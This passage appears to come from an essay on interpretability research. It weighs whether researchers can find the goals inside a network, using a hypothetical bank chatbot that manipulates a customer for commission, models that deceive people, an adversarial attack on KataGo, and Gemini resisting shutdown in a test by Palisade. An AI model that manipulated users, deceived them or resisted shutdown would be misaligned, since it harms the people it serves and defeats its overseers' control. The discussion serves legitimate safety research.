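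Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the definition to distinguish one field from others, and they say that other kinds of interpretability are also useful. The model-level condition sometimes excludes what people most need to explain. Bushnaq imagines an agent that is told to make a T-shirt and tries to start a T-shirt business. The agent may be well described as wanting lots of T-shirts to exist, but that goal could depend as much on the prompt and the surrounding software as on the network.

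### Advice and manipulation

Some of the distinctions that matter most for safety may not show up in low-level structure. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a fund has low fees. It may be advising her or steering her towards the fund because the bank earns a commission. Either way, it has to represent the fund, estimate what she already believes and predict how she will react, so a researcher who listed the chatbot's components might find the same ones in both cases.

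Segerie made a similar point about a function that becomes active when a model detects a gun. The function could serve self-defence or attack, so a researcher could describe it correctly without knowing whether it is dangerous. Bushnaq agreed that there may be no "lying component", only social skills that a model can use for lying among other things.

The argument is a good objection to inspecting components one at a time, but not to every way of looking inside a system. Suppose the manipulator would switch its recommendation if a different fund paid the commission, and the adviser would not. Since they would respond differently to the same input, the two must differ internally. Researchers could look for the difference by changing the chatbot's representation of the commission and checking whether its recommendation changes. The edit that replaced "reward" with "penalty" in translations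 of Claude Opus 4.6's activations was an experiment of this kind.

Such an experiment has to start from a knowledge-level question, because nobody would think of editing the commission without a hypothesis about motives. It would also leave part of the matter open, because a chatbot that wrongly believes the fund is best for the customer is giving her bad advice, not manipulating her, and one needs facts about the fund to know that the advice is bad. Researchers also have no agreed account of what a goal looks like inside a network. Bushnaq said in 2023 that they had no idea what in these models corresponds to a desire, and he wanted to study circuits partly to find out.

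### Predicting complex agents only roughly

Another argument for high-level descriptions is that detailed ones may be useless for prediction. *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) argues that an advanced AI system interacting with its surroundings may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can skip the steps the system itself goes through. The quickest way to find out what it will do would then be to run it in exactly that environment. An ecologist cannot say which tree will fill a given gap in a forest, but can roughly predict the forest's overall mix of species. Similarly, according to the essay, only coarse models of an AI system are likely to hold in new conditions, and their predictions will probably be limited.

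Commenters accepted that nobody will predict every action but disputed what this implies. One pointed out that people can't predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, yet anyone who roughly knew how it worked could predict that it would win. Knowing how a mechanism works can therefore support a general prediction. Another commenter said that people predict each other quite well from goals, habits and knowledge. The essay's author agreed, but replied that it is difficult to identify someone's intentions from data about their brain.

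Another commenter noted that irreducibility is a matter of degree. Wu and colleagues' explanation of the shuffling networks provided a shortcut for checking the accuracy of the networks it fitted. Those networks are tiny, and nobody knows how far such shortcuts extend to large models.

Coarse predictions can fail too. An observer who knew only KataGo's goal and its superhuman skill at Go would have expected it to beat the weak opponent that researchers trained against it. KataGo lost to that opponent because of a weakness that this description, though accurate, left out.

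### Whether such explanations exist, can be found and are enough

Much of this debate mixes up three questions: whether a network has a useful knowledge-level description, whether anyone can find it, and whether it would be enough for a particular purpose. Bushnaq's argument from simplicity addresses the first question, but it supports the existence of a short algorithm, which need not have a short summary in terms of beliefs and goals. Segerie doubted that models will have a single clear goal, and thought a system might deceive people without having a goal of doing so. If he is right, a search for the goal behind such deception would fail however good the tools were.

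Amodei's warning about behaviour and the record of failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite against mechanistic work both concern finding the description, and neither shows that it doesn't exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify a further obstacle, "alien concepts", which matter to a network's computation but which people could not understand even with help. The field depends on the conjecture that there are few of them, for which Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument. Chess grandmasters did learn new concepts from AlphaZero, which is mildly encouraging, but the researchers had discarded any concept that a weaker version of the program could not learn.

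Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". The explanation that Gemini misread its priorities was enough to fix the problem in Palisade's test, but not for a developer who needs to be sure that a model will never resist shutdown. According to Nanda, no method at any level can guarantee that.
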